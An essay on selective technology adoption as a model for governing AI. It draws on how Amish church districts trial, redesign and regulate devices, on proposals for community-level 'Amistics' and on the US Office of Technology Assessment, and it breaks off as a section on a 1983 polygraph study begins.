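# Selective adoption of technology as a model for governing AI capabilities

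## What it means to screen technologies one by one

Selective adoption means deciding deliberately, one technology at a time, whether to accept it, accept it with changes or refuse it. The Amish, a Christian people of North America who still travel by horse and buggy, are the best-known example. They do without television and do not own cars, but they readily buy gas grills, shop tools and camping equipment, according to Elizabethtown College's *Technology* (2013). Governments have tried something similar by other means. The United States Congress created an office in 1972 to study new technologies for it, Denmark has put such questions to panels of ordinary citizens, and a number of countries have refused genetically modified crops that others grow.

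Can a society decide in this way which AI capabilities to accept, and does the decision last when others decide differently? Zuckerman (2024), in *The Amish approach to AI*, asked for an "Amish-inspired conversation" about what people want from these systems and whether the changes are worth their drawbacks. The New Atlantis' *Why We Need Amistics for AI* uses the word "Amistics" for the habit of deciding together how to live with a technology. Both assume that people can direct technology. Most scholars of technology would agree, since they hold that societies shape technology at least as much as technology shapes societies. Yet Technology and Society's *Is the AI “Revolution” the Latest Example of Technological Change Driving History?* points out that nearly every influential American who speaks about AI describes it as in some basic way out of control. On that view, people can do little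 more than put up guardrails and adapt.

### Selective adoption and its alternatives

The Amish decide on technologies one by one, though outsiders often think they reject technology altogether. Nolt's *You hold the whole world in your hand* (2015) begins with an Amish man who holds patents and runs a manufacturing shop full of up-to-date machine tools but will not have a cell phone. He has to make choices that blanket rejection would not require. Selective adoption also allows people to change a technology and then accept it. *How the Amish Let Technology in Without Letting It Take Over*, in The MIT Press Reader, describes a computer that Allen Hoover, a horse-and-buggy Mennonite, built for fellow believers in 2005. It handles documents, spreadsheets and invoices and leaves out features the Amish might object to.

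Ordinary safety regulators generally assume that people may have a product, such as a car or a boiler, provided it meets a standard, and they often set the standard late. Parson's *Social Control of Technological Risks* describes environmental regulation as stuck catching up with products that are already in wide use and have defenders. Under selective adoption, a group first decides whether it wants a technology at all, even if it works perfectly and injures nobody. An Amish publication that Nolt quotes concedes that driving a car is hardly wrong in itself. The objection is that families with cars scatter in all directions and end up leading separate lives. The two approaches overlap in practice, because a study of a technology's social effects may well lead to a safety rule.

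A general halt stops a whole field without distinguishing between the technologies in it. Microsoft co-founder Bill Gates described something similar when he said in a podcast interview that robots will build houses and do surgery unless people choose to "massively slow down or stop". Harding, in *Bill Gates Says Some Will Live 'Like The Amish'*, reports that he also expected many people might choose to live away from the technological frontier, as the Amish do. The Amish are more selective than either of these, with separate policies for telephones, tractors, batteries and other technologies rather than one for the frontier as a whole.

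### Five features of a screening scheme

In screening, a group examines a technology before or while it spreads, then makes a decision or a recommendation. One form of screening is technology assessment, the organised study of a technology's likely effects to inform public decisions. Five features are enough to describe any screening scheme.

Part of screening technologies one by one is settling whether everyone affected, their representatives, or specialists will decide. The New Atlantis complains that leading AI companies and many researchers skip this step by taking "we" to mean the whole human race and then speaking for it.

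A group can rule on a device (no televisions), a use (riding in a car is allowed but owning one is not) or a capability, meaning what a thing can do regardless of who does it.

Wetmore (2007), in *Amish Technology*, found that the Amish apply an unusually demanding test to technologies. A technology must reinforce their tradition, culture and religion, not just be compatible with them. Most public bodies have no such agreed test and list benefits and harms instead.

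Screening can be binding, with the power to stop adoption, or advisory, in which case it only informs those who have that power. This distinction matters more than any other on this list for whether a refusal has any practical effect, though advice that lawmakers regularly follow may do more than a binding rule that nobody enforces.

Screening processes differ in whether their decisions can be reversed. A group may be able to withdraw permission after a trial or lift a ban it regrets, or its first decision may be permanent because too much has come to depend on it.

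The table compares three schemes. The first column covers the Amish church district, or local congregation, and its Ordnung, the mostly unwritten rules that each district sets for itself. The second covers the Office of Technology Assessment, a congressional body. The third covers the consensus conference, a Danish procedure from the late 1980s in which a small lay panel questions experts in public and writes a joint report.

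| | Amish church district | Office of Technology Assessment (US) | Danish consensus conference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | Baptised members, guided by a bishop and ministers | Congress, after a study by the office's staff and outside experts | Parliament and other authorities, after a report by 12 to 16 lay citizens |
| Unit judged | Mostly uses: ownership, place and purpose; a few devices outright | Applications of a technology, and government programmes | A disputed issue in science or technology |
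| Criterion | Effect on faith, family and dependence on one another | Probable benefits and harms, with no single test | The panel's own values, worked out in discussion |
| Power | Binding on members | Advisory | Advisory |
| Reversible? | Yes; members review the rules twice a year | Congress can legislate again or ask for a new study | The report fixes nothing; authorities can change course |

A district's authority over its members rests on their consent. Members promise at baptism to obey the Ordnung and accept that breaking the promise may bring discipline or even excommunication, as Elizabethtown College explains. Neither of the public bodies had comparable authority. By law, the American office's findings were to serve as "one factor" in Congress's deliberations, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Office of Technology Assessment* (2020), and Congress stopped funding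 the office in 1995 without repealing the statute behind it. Perko (2025) describes the Danish panel's document as likewise meant to inform decision-makers and the public. Of the three schemes, only the district can refuse a technology, but it is also by far the smallest and governs only people who have agreed to be governed. Anyone who wants to apply its lessons to AI has to account for its small size and its reliance on consent.

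### Competitive pressure, and what it means for a limit to hold

A group that refuses a technology usually lives among others who may use it. Competitive pressure is the loss of income, security or members that the group suffers when they do.

Market pressure is the loss of income. Nolt reports that Amish businesspeople argued that telephones had become essential to their livelihood, especially once the 2009 recession increased competition for customers. The owner of an Amish meat counter in a Philadelphia market told a reporter, "You have to do what you have to do to stay in business" (quoted in Peaceful Societies, 2017). But the manufacturer without a cell phone faces the same market, so the pressure does not affect everyone equally.

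A country that renounces a technology may fear that a rival state will field it as a weapon, or that its own farmers and factories will lose business to foreign competitors who still use it. Chesterman (2025), in *Silicon Sovereigns*, observes that states outside the European Union have been wary of new AI laws because they fear losing a competitive advantage or driving innovation elsewhere. This fear discourages regulation before any country has lost anything. Gates argued that government should take responsibility because companies with several rivals cannot, but governments have rivals too.

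Membership pressure arises when a community loses people because of its restrictions. The Amish baptismal vow binds only those who take it, so a young person who wants a car or a smartphone badly enough can decline baptism. A community may keep its rule but shrink. Nations and companies face similar pressure when skilled workers move to places with fewer restrictions.

A limit holds if the rule survives, people obey it, and it still serves the purpose for which the group made it. A rule can meet some of these conditions and fail others. In 2014 Amish parents near Lancaster, Pennsylvania, asked a businessman to warn their teenagers and young adults about internet-connected phones. By Nolt's account, many of the young people and a good number of the parents already had cell phones, so obedience to any rule against internet-connected phones would have been patchy. People can also obey a rule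 that no longer serves its purpose. If a district reaffirms its ban on telephones in the home without saying how far from the house the shared phone must stand, a phone in a shed beside the kitchen door complies with the ban but restores most of what the ban was meant to prevent.

Revision is harder to judge, because a group that changes its rule after looking at the results may be doing what selective adoption requires, or it may be giving in and justifying it afterwards. The useful evidence is whether the new rule still protects what the old one did. It also matters whether anyone had much to gain by breaking the limit, since a lasting ban proves very little if nobody wanted what it prohibited.

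### The Collingridge dilemma

Every screening scheme faces a problem of timing, which the British scholar David Collingridge put in its standard form in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Early in a technology's life, people can still change it but do not know enough about its harms to justify doing so. Genus and Stirling's *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* quotes the book on what happens later: "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow".

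*Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* (Croy, 1996) retells Collingridge's own example, the motor car. In 1908 it would have been easy to change how cars were designed and used, but nobody could have predicted the smog, the lead in petrol or the effects on social life. Today the harms are plain, but the car is very hard to change. Technologies grow to depend on one another, so changing one requires changing many others.

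Collingridge thought better forecasting was a hopeless remedy. He advised people to prefer decisions that are easy to correct, where mistakes show up quickly and are inexpensive to undo, and to keep several technical options open rather than rely on one. The Amish do something like this when a district lets a few members try a device for months or years and then asks them to give it up. Croy objected that keeping decisions correctable costs money. If nobody in 1908 could foresee air pollution, nobody could have estimated how much to spend on being able to fix it. Croy also argued that it may be reasonable to accept less flexibility when a problem is urgent. The objection seems right that some forecasting is unavoidable, but reversible steps still seem preferable when they are inexpensive.

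The dilemma is not absolute, either. The Wilson Center's *Reinventing Technology Assessment* (2010) notes that many western European countries ended up with a more even mix of cars, public transport and cycle lanes than the United States, and that critics such as Lewis Mumford were writing about the American road system while it was still taking shape. Parson argues that new technologies often do damage through familiar materials, such as exhaust gases, whose behaviour scientists already understand, and that industrial countries have controlled many such risks fairly well. He thinks they have done worse with "diffuse, expansive, and weakly defined technological capabilities", a description that fits AI fairly well. Chesterman applies the dilemma to AI and adds that a government that acts early may drive the industry abroad. Competitive pressure thus makes control harder at the early stage,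 when Collingridge thought it would be easy.

### What there is to screen in an AI model

An AI model is a computer program that gets most of its behaviour from training rather than from rules written for every task. Its developers use an automatic process to adjust a vast set of numbers inside the program, over many rounds, until its outputs match a huge collection of examples or score well on set exercises. The finished model takes text, images or other data and produces text, pictures, computer code or instructions to other software. One model can translate a contract, tutor a child in algebra and look for errors in a program. Its developers may discover some of its abilities only by testing it.

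A capability is something a model is able to do, whether or not anyone is permitted to use it for that. A use is someone's application of the model for a particular purpose. For example, a hospital's technicians can use a model's ability to find security flaws in software to repair their systems, and a thief can use the same ability to break into them. A legislature can punish the thief, and the company that runs the model can train it to refuse suspicious requests, but the model still has the ability. If the developer could remove it, both the thief and the hospital would lose it.

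Electricity is hard for the Amish to screen because the same supply can power both approved and forbidden devices. An inverter converts battery current into the kind that ordinary appliances need, but a summary of Wetmore's work by Peaceful Societies notes the danger that this current could also power a television or a computer. The public grid makes the problem larger because it supplies unlimited power to every room, ready for any device. Nolt explains that most Amish groups refuse the grid for this reason and choose a separate source of power for each thing they have approved, such as batteries for clocks and propane for refrigerators. In effect, they reject a general capability and approve its uses one at a time. This is harder for a regulator of AI because a neighbour can notice a television, while permitted and forbidden uses of a model may look alike to anyone not reading the exchange.

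### Five positions

Three groups of advocates want AI governance to borrow from the schemes in the table. Supporters of community choice believe the people who will live with a technology should make a binding decision about it. Supporters of expert assessment would leave the decision to elected lawmakers, with a neutral staff to study the consequences. Supporters of participatory technology assessment, in which lay citizens weigh the evidence and write the findings, reply that such studies contain value judgments that experts have no special standing to make. The Wilson Center criticised the American office on these grounds, but wanted expert analysis to continue alongside the citizens' panels.

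People reject selective adoption on two different grounds. Some argue that it cannot survive competition, because whoever refuses a useful technology loses income, security or members to those who accept it, and eventually gives in. This is a prediction, which a person could believe with regret. Others argue that delaying or refusing technologies deprives people of benefits larger than the harms avoided. They can accept that limits last, and may see that as part of the harm.

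The advocates disagree with each other mainly about who should judge and whether advice is enough. They disagree with the first opposing camp about how well limits have held under pressure in the past, and with the second about how to count forgone benefits. All three proposals can work only if AI capabilities are separable enough for someone to accept one and refuse another.

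## The case for community choice: how Amish churches decide

Supporters of community choice point to the Amish because an Amish church district can refuse a technology and expect its members to go along. Districts are small, usually sixteen to twenty households by Nolt's estimate. Those with similar rules form loose affiliations, whose ministers preach in one another's services. Elizabethtown College counts more than forty affiliations but says the local district has final authority, so two neighbouring congregations can reach different decisions about the same device.

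### From trial to rule

The process often starts with one person who wants to try something. Kevin Kelly, a technology writer who has visited the Amish several times, illustrates this in The Technium's *Amish Hackers* with a man he calls Ivan, who is always the first to try new gadgets. Ivan works out how a gadget would fit Amish life and takes the idea to his bishop. The bishop tells him to go ahead, provided he is ready to give it up if the church decides it is not helping him or is hurting others. According to a story Kelly heard, cell phones arrived this way. Two ministers who also worked as building contractors asked to use them, and the reluctant bishops suggested keeping the phones in the vans of the ministers' hired drivers. The arrangement seemed to work, and other contractors copied it.

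People do not always ask the church for permission before introducing a technology. Allen Hoover, a Mennonite, built a pared-down computer for Plain people (the Amish and similar traditional groups). In The Inquirer's *This Plain businessman started a computer service for the Amish* (2026), he recalls that he held a few meetings with businesspeople to learn what they needed but never asked the church. He now thinks that was probably a mistake.

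While the trial runs, neighbours, relatives and ministers watch how the device affects people. A few Amish tried credit cards, presumably for their businesses at first, but over time the bishops noticed overspending and crippling interest. The debt also harmed families and fellow church members, who had to help the debtors recover. According to Kelly, the elders ruled against the cards after this trial period.

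Kelly contrasts this with the precautionary principle, under which nobody should use a new technology until someone has shown that it is harmless. The Amish let enthusiasts try things until harm appears. This seems to conflict with his remark that the Amish start by saying no, and with Nolt's statement that the burden of proof always lies on change, but the statements are consistent if trying a technology is separate from approving it. A person may experiment without proving anything, but the church doesn't have to accept the technology permanently, and a bishop can still say no years later.

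A district can also collect evidence without taking any risk itself. Wetmore told Quartz that the Amish "use us as an experiment", watching what happens to people in the outside world before deciding whether they want the same. Amish America's *What is the Amish Ordnung?* describes a similar "wait and see" approach between districts, in which one holds back to learn how a technology affects another. Kelly's impression is that the Amish adopt the technologies they accept about half a century after everyone else, when the benefits and drawbacks are clear and the device is cheap. Waiting eases the Collingridge dilemma for a district because it can see a technology's effects while it is still free to refuse. Not everyone can wait, since somebody has to adopt the technology before others can learn from it.

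According to Nolt, members weigh tradition, practical need and the opinions of neighbouring districts, mostly in informal conversation. The bishop cannot decide for the church, but he controls the agenda of members' meetings. He can delay ratifying a change, or quietly ignore one that is already spreading. Baptised men and women have equal votes, although only men become ministers. Nolt mentions anecdotal evidence that women's opinions have sometimes been decisive.

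Each district reviews its Ordnung twice a year, before the spring and autumn communion services. It holds a council meeting about two weeks ahead of communion. One part is for members only, and unbaptised young people wait outside, according to Amish America's *Council Meeting in the Amish Church*. The Amish call this part *Abstellung*, which means putting something away or placing it off-limits. In this part, members go over the rules, usually from memory, and the leaders ask them to agree. Communion takes place only when the congregation is "at peace", according to Elizabethtown College's *Religious Rituals*, which is a stricter condition than a majority vote. A few determined dissenters can in principle delay a rite that everyone values, so both they and the majority have a reason to compromise.

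The review mostly confirms old custom. Nolt points out that members therefore have the most room to experiment with new devices, which no custom covers yet.

If a member keeps something the church has forbidden, the ministers visit and ask the person to "put away" the device. A member who refuses repeated appeals may face excommunication, which brings *Meidung*, or social shunning. The offender can confess before the bishop or the church and usually return to full membership after about six weeks. An Amishman who had twice been under the ban told Amish America that churches shun very reluctantly and only as a last resort, though the effect can be devastating. Sanctions also depend on someone noticing the offence. *Tech-savvy Amish*, Anabaptist World's review of Lindsay Ems's book on Amish technology, observes that a member cannot easily hide a car, but a bishop has trouble telling whether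 someone has put away a smartphone or merely hidden it.

When a district cannot agree, unanimity comes partly from the departure of those who disagree. *Amish Workarounds* (Ems, 2014) recounts the anthropologist Dachang Cong's study of a 1980s dispute over kerosene refrigerators in a northern Indiana settlement. Most members favoured the refrigerators, but some church leaders opposed them. Many of the churches accepted them, one conservative bishop was out of office by the end, and a small group left for southern Michigan to live more strictly. Cong concluded that accepting the refrigerators had kept most of the community together.

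Amish America's *2013 Amish Conference* reproduces a talk by an Old Order Amishman from Lancaster County, Pennsylvania, who warned against making the process sound too orderly. He said that no authoritative council meets to issue dos and don'ts. Ministers discuss the Ordnung at their own meetings twice a year, but changes seldom get explicit approval and instead happen gradually, often by default. His main example was the move from farming to trades and small businesses after land prices in the area doubled, tripled or more in under fifteen years from the 1970s. Individuals changed how they worked because they had families to feed, and the church acted as a "governor or regulator of change", like the governor that limits an engine's speed. His description suggests that a district controls the pace of adoption more reliably than its direction, and anyone who borrows the model should probably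 expect the same.

### What the church looks for

Genetically modified corn shows that a very new technology can pass the Amish test if it supports their old way of living. Many Europeans refuse the corn, but the Amish farmers Kelly met are keen on it. An insect called the corn borer weakens the stalks until some topple over. Large modern harvesters pick up fallen stalks easily, but Amish farmers harvest partly by hand and have to lift each one. The modified corn produces a toxin that kills the borer, so fewer stalks fall. The farmers could therefore keep their old, debt-free equipment, and their sons could go on working the family farm with them.

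Amish churches judge a technology by its effect on the community. Describing a council meeting, a minister quoted by Wetmore said of new ideas and inventions, "If they affect us adversely, we are wary", according to Peaceful Societies. Nolt writes that the churches worry most that a technology will make individuals self-reliant and independent of one another. This is why the rules vary by setting. They are strictest in schools, most of which have only a clock, a heating stove and a hand pump for water. Homes come next, because families raise children and congregations worship there. The rules are looser in barns and workshops, and looser still on distant building sites.

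Wetmore found a second consideration, which has little to do with what a device does. The Amish keep some technologies, most obviously the horse and buggy, because these set them apart from their neighbours. The refrigerators Cong describes were easier to accept partly because they were out of sight in the kitchen and so did not change the visible signs of being Amish, such as plain clothes and horses in the fields. A national government could copy the first consideration and ask how a technology will affect family or neighbourhood life, but it would have much less use for the second.

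### Cars, telephones and electricity

An outright ban is only one of the decisions available to a district. Several others let members have part of what a technology offers.

Amish churches forbid members to own cars but let them ride in cars driven by others. When cars first appeared, the Amish noticed that drivers left the area to shop or see the sights instead of buying locally and visiting family, friends or the sick on Sundays. Cars also let people show off. Buggies all travel at about 10 or 12 miles an hour and look much alike, and Wetmore reports that the Amish value them as a social equaliser. But many Amish men now work away from home and travel in vans with non-Amish drivers. Nolt argues that this is not hypocritical, because a person who hires a driver gives up control and depends on somebody else, and the rule was meant to preserve that dependence. Hiring a driver also costs money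 and takes planning, which presumably discourages casual trips.

An Amish district can move a device out of the home instead of banning it, as happened with the telephone. Amish households in Lancaster County installed telephones in the early 1900s, then disconnected them together in 1910 after gossip over the lines had led to a series of conflicts. The church concluded that a telephone removes the expressions, dress and silences that people read when they talk face to face. Members still needed to make some calls, so families put up shared booths at the ends of farm lanes. The walk discouraged all but essential calls. Some Amish shops still advertise a "best time to call", such as 6:30 to 7 in the morning, when the owner will be standing beside an outdoor phone.

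Most churches forbid connecting to the public electricity grid, but members can still power many things without it. Ems visited a furniture workshop whose owner, a bishop she calls Leon, ran fluorescent lights and modern power tools from a diesel generator in a small shack. He had a smaller generator at home for the washing machine and the wells. Many of his neighbours charged buggy lights, torches and phones with solar panels, which some Amish describe as hooking up to "God's grid".

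Other workshops use a diesel engine to compress air and pipe it to their tools. Compressed air can drive saws, sanders and even kitchen blenders once a mechanic has replaced the electric motor, but it cannot run a screen. Wetmore quotes a minister who remarked that the Amish had yet to find a way of powering a television from compressed air. This limitation is useful to a church because the choice of power supply rules out a whole group of devices without anyone having to inspect each house.

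### Redesigning a device

The black-box phone came out of a disagreement in one of the Indiana settlements that Ems studied. About 100 construction crews left the settlement every day and had to stay in touch with customers and home. Many members already had cell phones, and several ministers wanted them to give the phones up. The ministers feared that private text messages could help people conduct affairs, and that smartphones would tempt them with pornography.

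An ordinary landline phone settled the matter, at least for some. An attachment, the black box, connects it to the cellular network, and the device draws power from a vehicle's cigarette lighter. One business owner showed Ems a version in a plywood box that a crew could take on the road. According to the MIT Press Reader, the makers left out texting and internet access because those were the channels the ministers worried about. They also deliberately made the phone less convenient. It is too bulky for a pocket, the crew shares it, and everyone nearby can hear the conversation, so members can hold each other to account.

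Nolt found a similar bargain in districts in Illinois, Indiana and Pennsylvania. Members who had cell phones got rid of them, and in return the churches accepted a box that carries calls over the air to an old-fashioned cordless phone. The churches also made a concession, since these phones were easier to bring into a house than a phone booth at the end of a lane. In Nolt's view, the important result was that members could discuss telephones separately from the internet and judge each on its merits. By 2026, growing numbers of Amish around the country were using black-box phones every day, according to Amish America's *The Amish “Black Box” Phone*.

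Hoover's computer, the Classic Word Processor, went on sale in 2004 according to The Inquirer, or in 2005 according to Ems. The early models had no modem, phone port, internet connection, email or fax, because Hoover wanted the machine to be "separate from the world". They had no games, music, sound or photographs, because he meant it for business, not amusement. Buyers could not add their own programs because, Hoover says, his children would find ways of using an ordinary computer that he had no idea of. He also wanted every unit to be exactly alike, and says that fifty ordinary computers in fifty homes soon become fifty different systems. This uniformity makes supervision much easier, since a minister has to learn only one machine to understand all of them.

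The computer runs on Linux, a free operating system, and still has word processing, spreadsheets, drawing, computer-aided design and an accounting system that Hoover's business developed. He estimates that he sells about 400 a year.

People queued to see the Classic at a trade show for Plain businesses, but some communities banned it for coming too close to the world of computers, and Hoover says he understands them perfectly. More often, communities that had started with the Classic grew dissatisfied because he would not let them add programs, made their own machines, and "eventually drifted into the internet world". In the Inquirer, he complains that one side blames him for getting into computers at all and the other for not allowing more connections. Redesign can evidently separate wanted functions from unwanted ones, but only as long as the maker refuses to add the missing parts and customers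 do not go elsewhere.

### Influence without rules

Ems identifies three informal mechanisms that work alongside the Amish's formal rules on technology. One is teaching "proper use". Bishops, ministers and deacons do much of this in private and public conversations, where they also learn how members feel. A businessman told her that young people have to learn "the why" behind the limits. Teaching also happens at work. In Publishers Weekly's *Touring the Tech-Adjacent World of the Amish*, Ems recalls interviewing business owners in open offices where perhaps 15 to 20 employees could hear their boss give the approved answer to an awkward question about phones.

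Members also judge new arrangements by comparing them with old ones. Contractors defended the cell phone as a variation on the business landline, which most churches already allowed. One of them told Nolt that cell phones had become "okay 2.0". This reasoning saves a church from starting afresh with each device, but it can mislead when a new device resembles an old one only on the surface. Cell phones soon had cameras and internet access, and opponents argued that the comparison with landlines no longer held.

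Once a church has approved a workaround, using it properly can also become a symbol of belonging to the Amish, and doing otherwise sets a person apart. One businessman, whom Ems calls Amos, relies on non-Amish people he trusts for tasks he thinks he should not do himself. He compared the arrangement to his clothes, which make it harder for him to go places where he does not belong.

These mechanisms leave room for behaviour that looks like rule-breaking. Ems often met people who owned a cell phone although their church had a rule against it. One was a minister with a smartphone and a Facebook account, who believed that how a person uses a technology matters more than whether they use it. Ems sees this not as hypocrisy but as members adapting tools to their work and values through continual conversation with family and church. David Weaver-Zercher, a historian of American religion, is less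 convinced. Reviewing her book for Anabaptist World, he compares her argument to being told that his son respects his values because the son breaks the rules only when his father is not looking. He describes an unspoken deal in which ministers preach against the devices but seldom stop business owners from using them, and the owners keep their use discreet. Weaver-Zercher seems right that concealment is a poor sign of agreement. But the deal may still keep phones and computers less central to Amish life than they are elsewhere, and he accepts that it does.

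### The argument for applying this to AI

The word "Amistics" comes from Neal Stephenson's novel *Seveneves* (2015), in which the descendants of a few survivors of the destruction of life on Earth build a new civilisation over five thousand years. They use the word for the decisions different cultures make about "which technologies they would, and would not, make part of their lives". All cultures make such decisions, often without noticing. Stephenson's characters named the practice after the Amish because the Amish made these decisions consciously.

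In his New Atlantis essay on Amistics, Brian Boyd also begins by observing that people always end up with some pattern of technology use, and that if they do not choose one deliberately, companies, habit and profit will determine it. He cites the American debate about smartphones, which took place only after the phones had spread, largely through research into a teenage mental health crisis.

Boyd then argues that a group must know how it wants to live before it can judge a technology. The Amish know what they want to protect before a device arrives. In his view, Americans work in the opposite order. They let a technology develop, then produce an "ethics of" it, using terms such as privacy, bias and innovation as though everybody agreed on what they meant.

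Boyd thinks no one can supply these ends for the whole human race. The most serious attempt he knows of is an experiment by the Meaning Alignment Institute, with funding from OpenAI. A chatbot asked roughly 500 people how it should answer hard moral questions, then asked the reasons for their replies. It summarised each person's underlying value on a "card". Participants then voted on which of two values was wiser in a given situation, and the researchers combined the votes into a "moral graph". About 89 percent agreed that the graph represented their preferred value fairly, even where others had not ranked it the wisest.

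Boyd calls this a genuine advance but thinks it cannot escape the philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre's objection that power belongs to whoever decides which alternatives people may choose between. In one test conversation, a parent said her son disliked his Ritalin, a drug for attention disorders, and was bored at school. The chatbot suggested talking to the doctor and thinking about what a good school day would look like. Boyd, as a fellow parent, might have said that the school was the problem and the boy should leave. He doubts OpenAI would ever accept the criticism such an answer would bring. He also rejects the opposite approach, in which people speak for the oppressed against the powerful, because whoever gains authority that way is open to the same accusation.

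That leaves groups larger than one person and smaller than humanity. Boyd thinks people already settle such questions mainly with friends, congregations, school boards and neighbours. Parents find it much easier to refuse a child a phone when the child's friends do not have phones either. He therefore concludes that communities should decide which uses of AI to refuse and which to encourage. The uses he would encourage include tools that help less skilled workers do more valuable work. He also endorses the economists Daron Acemoglu, David Autor and Simon Johnson, who say the American tax code favours firms that automate over firms that hire.

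The claim about unnoticed choices is hard to dispute, and so is the claim that judging a technology requires some idea of what it is for. It is less clear that communities should therefore make the decisions. People who disagree about the good life can still agree on a particular prohibition, as governments with very different ideals did when they restricted chemical weapons. Boyd relies on this himself when he says the major powers should be able to see a shared benefit in letting AI target tanks and planes but not people.

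Mathias Risse, a political philosopher at Harvard, takes a different lesson from the Amish. In *Learning from the Amish*, Risse (2023) holds that technology is intensely political and never neutral, so in the age of AI its regulation should be about as central to ordinary politics as it is to the Amish. He draws mainly on the Marxist tradition, which has long studied technology's role in history, and distinguishes three senses in which technology is political: foundational, enframing and interactive. He thinks followers of John Rawls, the leading liberal philosopher of justice, also have good reason to recognise versions of these senses. Boyd distrusts the universal "we" and treats Rawls's search for principles that everyone could accept as the model for it. Risse's recommendation would be compatible with national regulation for a mixed population and does not require anyone to form a close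 community first.

Zuckerman applies the idea to his own profession. In 2024 he gave NotebookLM, a Google system that answers from documents its user supplies, a long paper by his laboratory about the size of YouTube. It produced a good abstract and footnoted its answers. When he asked whether snakes are amphibians, it replied that its documents were about social media. He had been telling students not to trust chatbots for accuracy, and he was uncomfortable to find that he could imagine relying on this one. If scholars exist to produce as much knowledge as possible, they should probably use such tools. But they also train younger people to read closely and connect ideas, and students who let a machine summarise for them may never learn how. Zuckerman wants academics to evaluate the tools as Amish elders would, by considering how they will affect the life of the group. A profession is a plausible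 setting for this because its members share some purposes and can set rules for their students. But the two purposes he names favour different choices, and he admits that he does not know which should prevail.

Ems makes a more modest proposal than the others. In a 2026 essay in The MIT Press Reader, she recommends that people approach smartphones, social media and AI collectively and accept only what meaningfully improves their lives. She says the Amish model can't be transplanted wholesale. She also writes that Amish society is no utopia, and that it limits schooling and medicine and strictly enforces gender roles.

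A more popular version of the idea leaves out the community. In *Approach Technology Like the Amish*, Newport proposes that readers replace Amish values with their own and the bishop's ruling with honest self-assessment, an approach he calls digital minimalism. It is easy to adopt, but the Amish consider the community essential. The Amish businessman who spoke to Lancaster teenagers in 2014 told them that advice to "make good choices" would not be enough, because individuals cannot do so consistently on their own. He thought internet phones were dangerous largely because they hid each person's choices from everyone else.

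### Who "we" are

The main objection is that the Amish procedure works for a small group with shared goals and real sanctions, and few groups that have to deal with AI are like that. Because members already agree about family, humility and separation from the world, they know at once that overspending on credit cards counts against the cards. A legislature would first have to argue about whether easy credit is a harm or a freedom. Small numbers also let people watch a trial closely and hear each other out before communion, and the baptismal vow and the threat of shunning make the resulting rule binding. Ems told Publishers Weekly that the lack of diversity and rigid gender roles make Amish methods difficult to adopt wholesale, and that the Amish have strong social bonds and their own economic structures, which spare them much of what others face.

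Kelly also thinks people outside Amish communities are good at trying new things but bad at giving them up, except as individuals. To follow the Amish, they would need to learn what he calls "social relinquishing", in which a group gives something up and its members support one another in doing without it. When he wrote, he had seen no evidence of this.

Ems warned in 2014 that the procedure might work well for devices with limited functions but need revision as devices became more versatile. She already saw smartphones causing this problem, and suggested that churches would have to rely more on training and example and less on rules about the device. A general-purpose AI model performs far more kinds of tasks than a smartphone did then.

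Boyd anticipates the objection about shared ends and concedes that many decisions have no coherent "we" to make them, such as how ChatGPT, which almost anyone can use, should reason about values. He suspects that even the head of a public school district may answer to too many groups to have one clear idea of what education is for. His reply is partly political and partly technical. The political part is to leave more decisions to smaller bodies, through American federalism and through subsidiarity, the Catholic teaching that the lowest competent level should decide. Citizens could then live under one constitution without agreeing on everything. He also wants people to rebuild the families, congregations and local ties that make joint decisions possible, which he thinks they should do for other reasons too.

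His technical proposal is for researchers to build several AIs, each faithful to a single tradition, such as Orthodox Judaism or classical liberalism, instead of trying to build one wise AI for everybody. A chatbot would decline certain moral questions until the user said which tradition the answer should come from. The Vatican, Israel and Bhutan might each run a project, and the systems could debate one another under human guidance.

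This answers much of the objection for households, schools and churches. A congregation can agree not to use AI companions, a school can keep essay-writing tools out of its classrooms, and neither has to persuade the rest of the country. Both have some shared purpose and can respond when a member breaks the agreement, although parents can move a child to another school far more easily than an Amish adult can leave the church.

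Community choice does much less for decisions about the most advanced models. A chatbot for each tradition would change the moral advice people get but not what the underlying model can do, and a developer could build all of the chatbots on one model that can also write software or find flaws in software. Refusing AI locally also doesn't protect a community from what others do with it. A town that declines to use a system can still lose jobs to firms that use it, or be attacked by someone using it. Boyd accepts that AI will affect everyone, including people who take no interest in it, and gives this as one reason the companies claim to speak for all humanity. The same fact limits how much any smaller group can decide alone.

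Boyd says little about who should decide whether a company may train a more capable model. He comes closest when he discusses lethal autonomous weapons, which he wants banned entirely. No congregation or school board can impose such a ban, and Boyd does not suggest that one should try. He asks readers to press their elected representatives for partial measures.

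## The case for expert advice to lawmakers: the Office of Technology Assessment

Only a national government can ban a class of weapons or license the developers of a technology, but most legislators know little about the technologies they vote on. Members of the US Congress were complaining about this by 1963. Senator Edward Bartlett said that the President could draw on the whole scientific community, while congressional committees often got their advice from the scientists who had conceived a programme and would spend the money on it. According to the Congressional Research Service, Representative Chuck Mosher described Congress in 1972 as "constantly outmanned and outgunned" by the experts of the executive agencies.

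Congress responded that year with the Technology Assessment Act, which created the Office of Technology Assessment. The office's basic function was to give Congress "early indications of the probable beneficial and adverse impacts" of applying a technology. People who want expert assessment of AI still treat it as their model.

### How the office worked

A board of twelve members of Congress governed the office, with six from each chamber and equal numbers from the two parties. The director sat on the board without a vote. The board appointed the director for up to six years, could dismiss the director early, and could subpoena witnesses and documents by majority vote. A separate advisory council consisted of ten members of the public, mostly scientists and engineers, and the heads of two other congressional agencies.

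A study could begin only if a committee chair or the board asked for it, or if the director proposed it after consulting the board. A committee's senior minority member could request a study only through the chair.

The office could only advise. No company had to wait for its findings before selling a product, and Congress could ignore them. The law also prohibited it from running laboratories, pilot plants or test facilities, so it relied on other people's evidence. But it could require executive agencies to hand over information.

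After a committee requested a study, OTA staff and outside contractors set its scope with help from an advisory panel. They then collected existing research, consulted experts and interested groups, and sent drafts to reviewers. The finished report set out options without recommending any. Jon Peha, an engineering professor who once worked for a House committee, thinks this suited Congress. The National Academies, the country's main scientific advisers, usually try to agree on a recommendation, but many members of Congress would rather see the pros and cons of each option and decide for themselves.

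Full assessments generally took 18 months to two years. The office produced about 750 publications in all, including full assessments, background papers, memoranda and workshop proceedings. From 1985 Congress limited the office to 143 permanent staff, and its annual budget reached $21.3 million in 1995.

### The polygraph study

In 1983 the office studied the polygraph, or lie detector. It records changes in a person's circulation, breathing and skin while an examiner asks questions. The instrument can't detect a lie by itself, so the examiner compares the person's responses to different questions and infers whether the answers are true.

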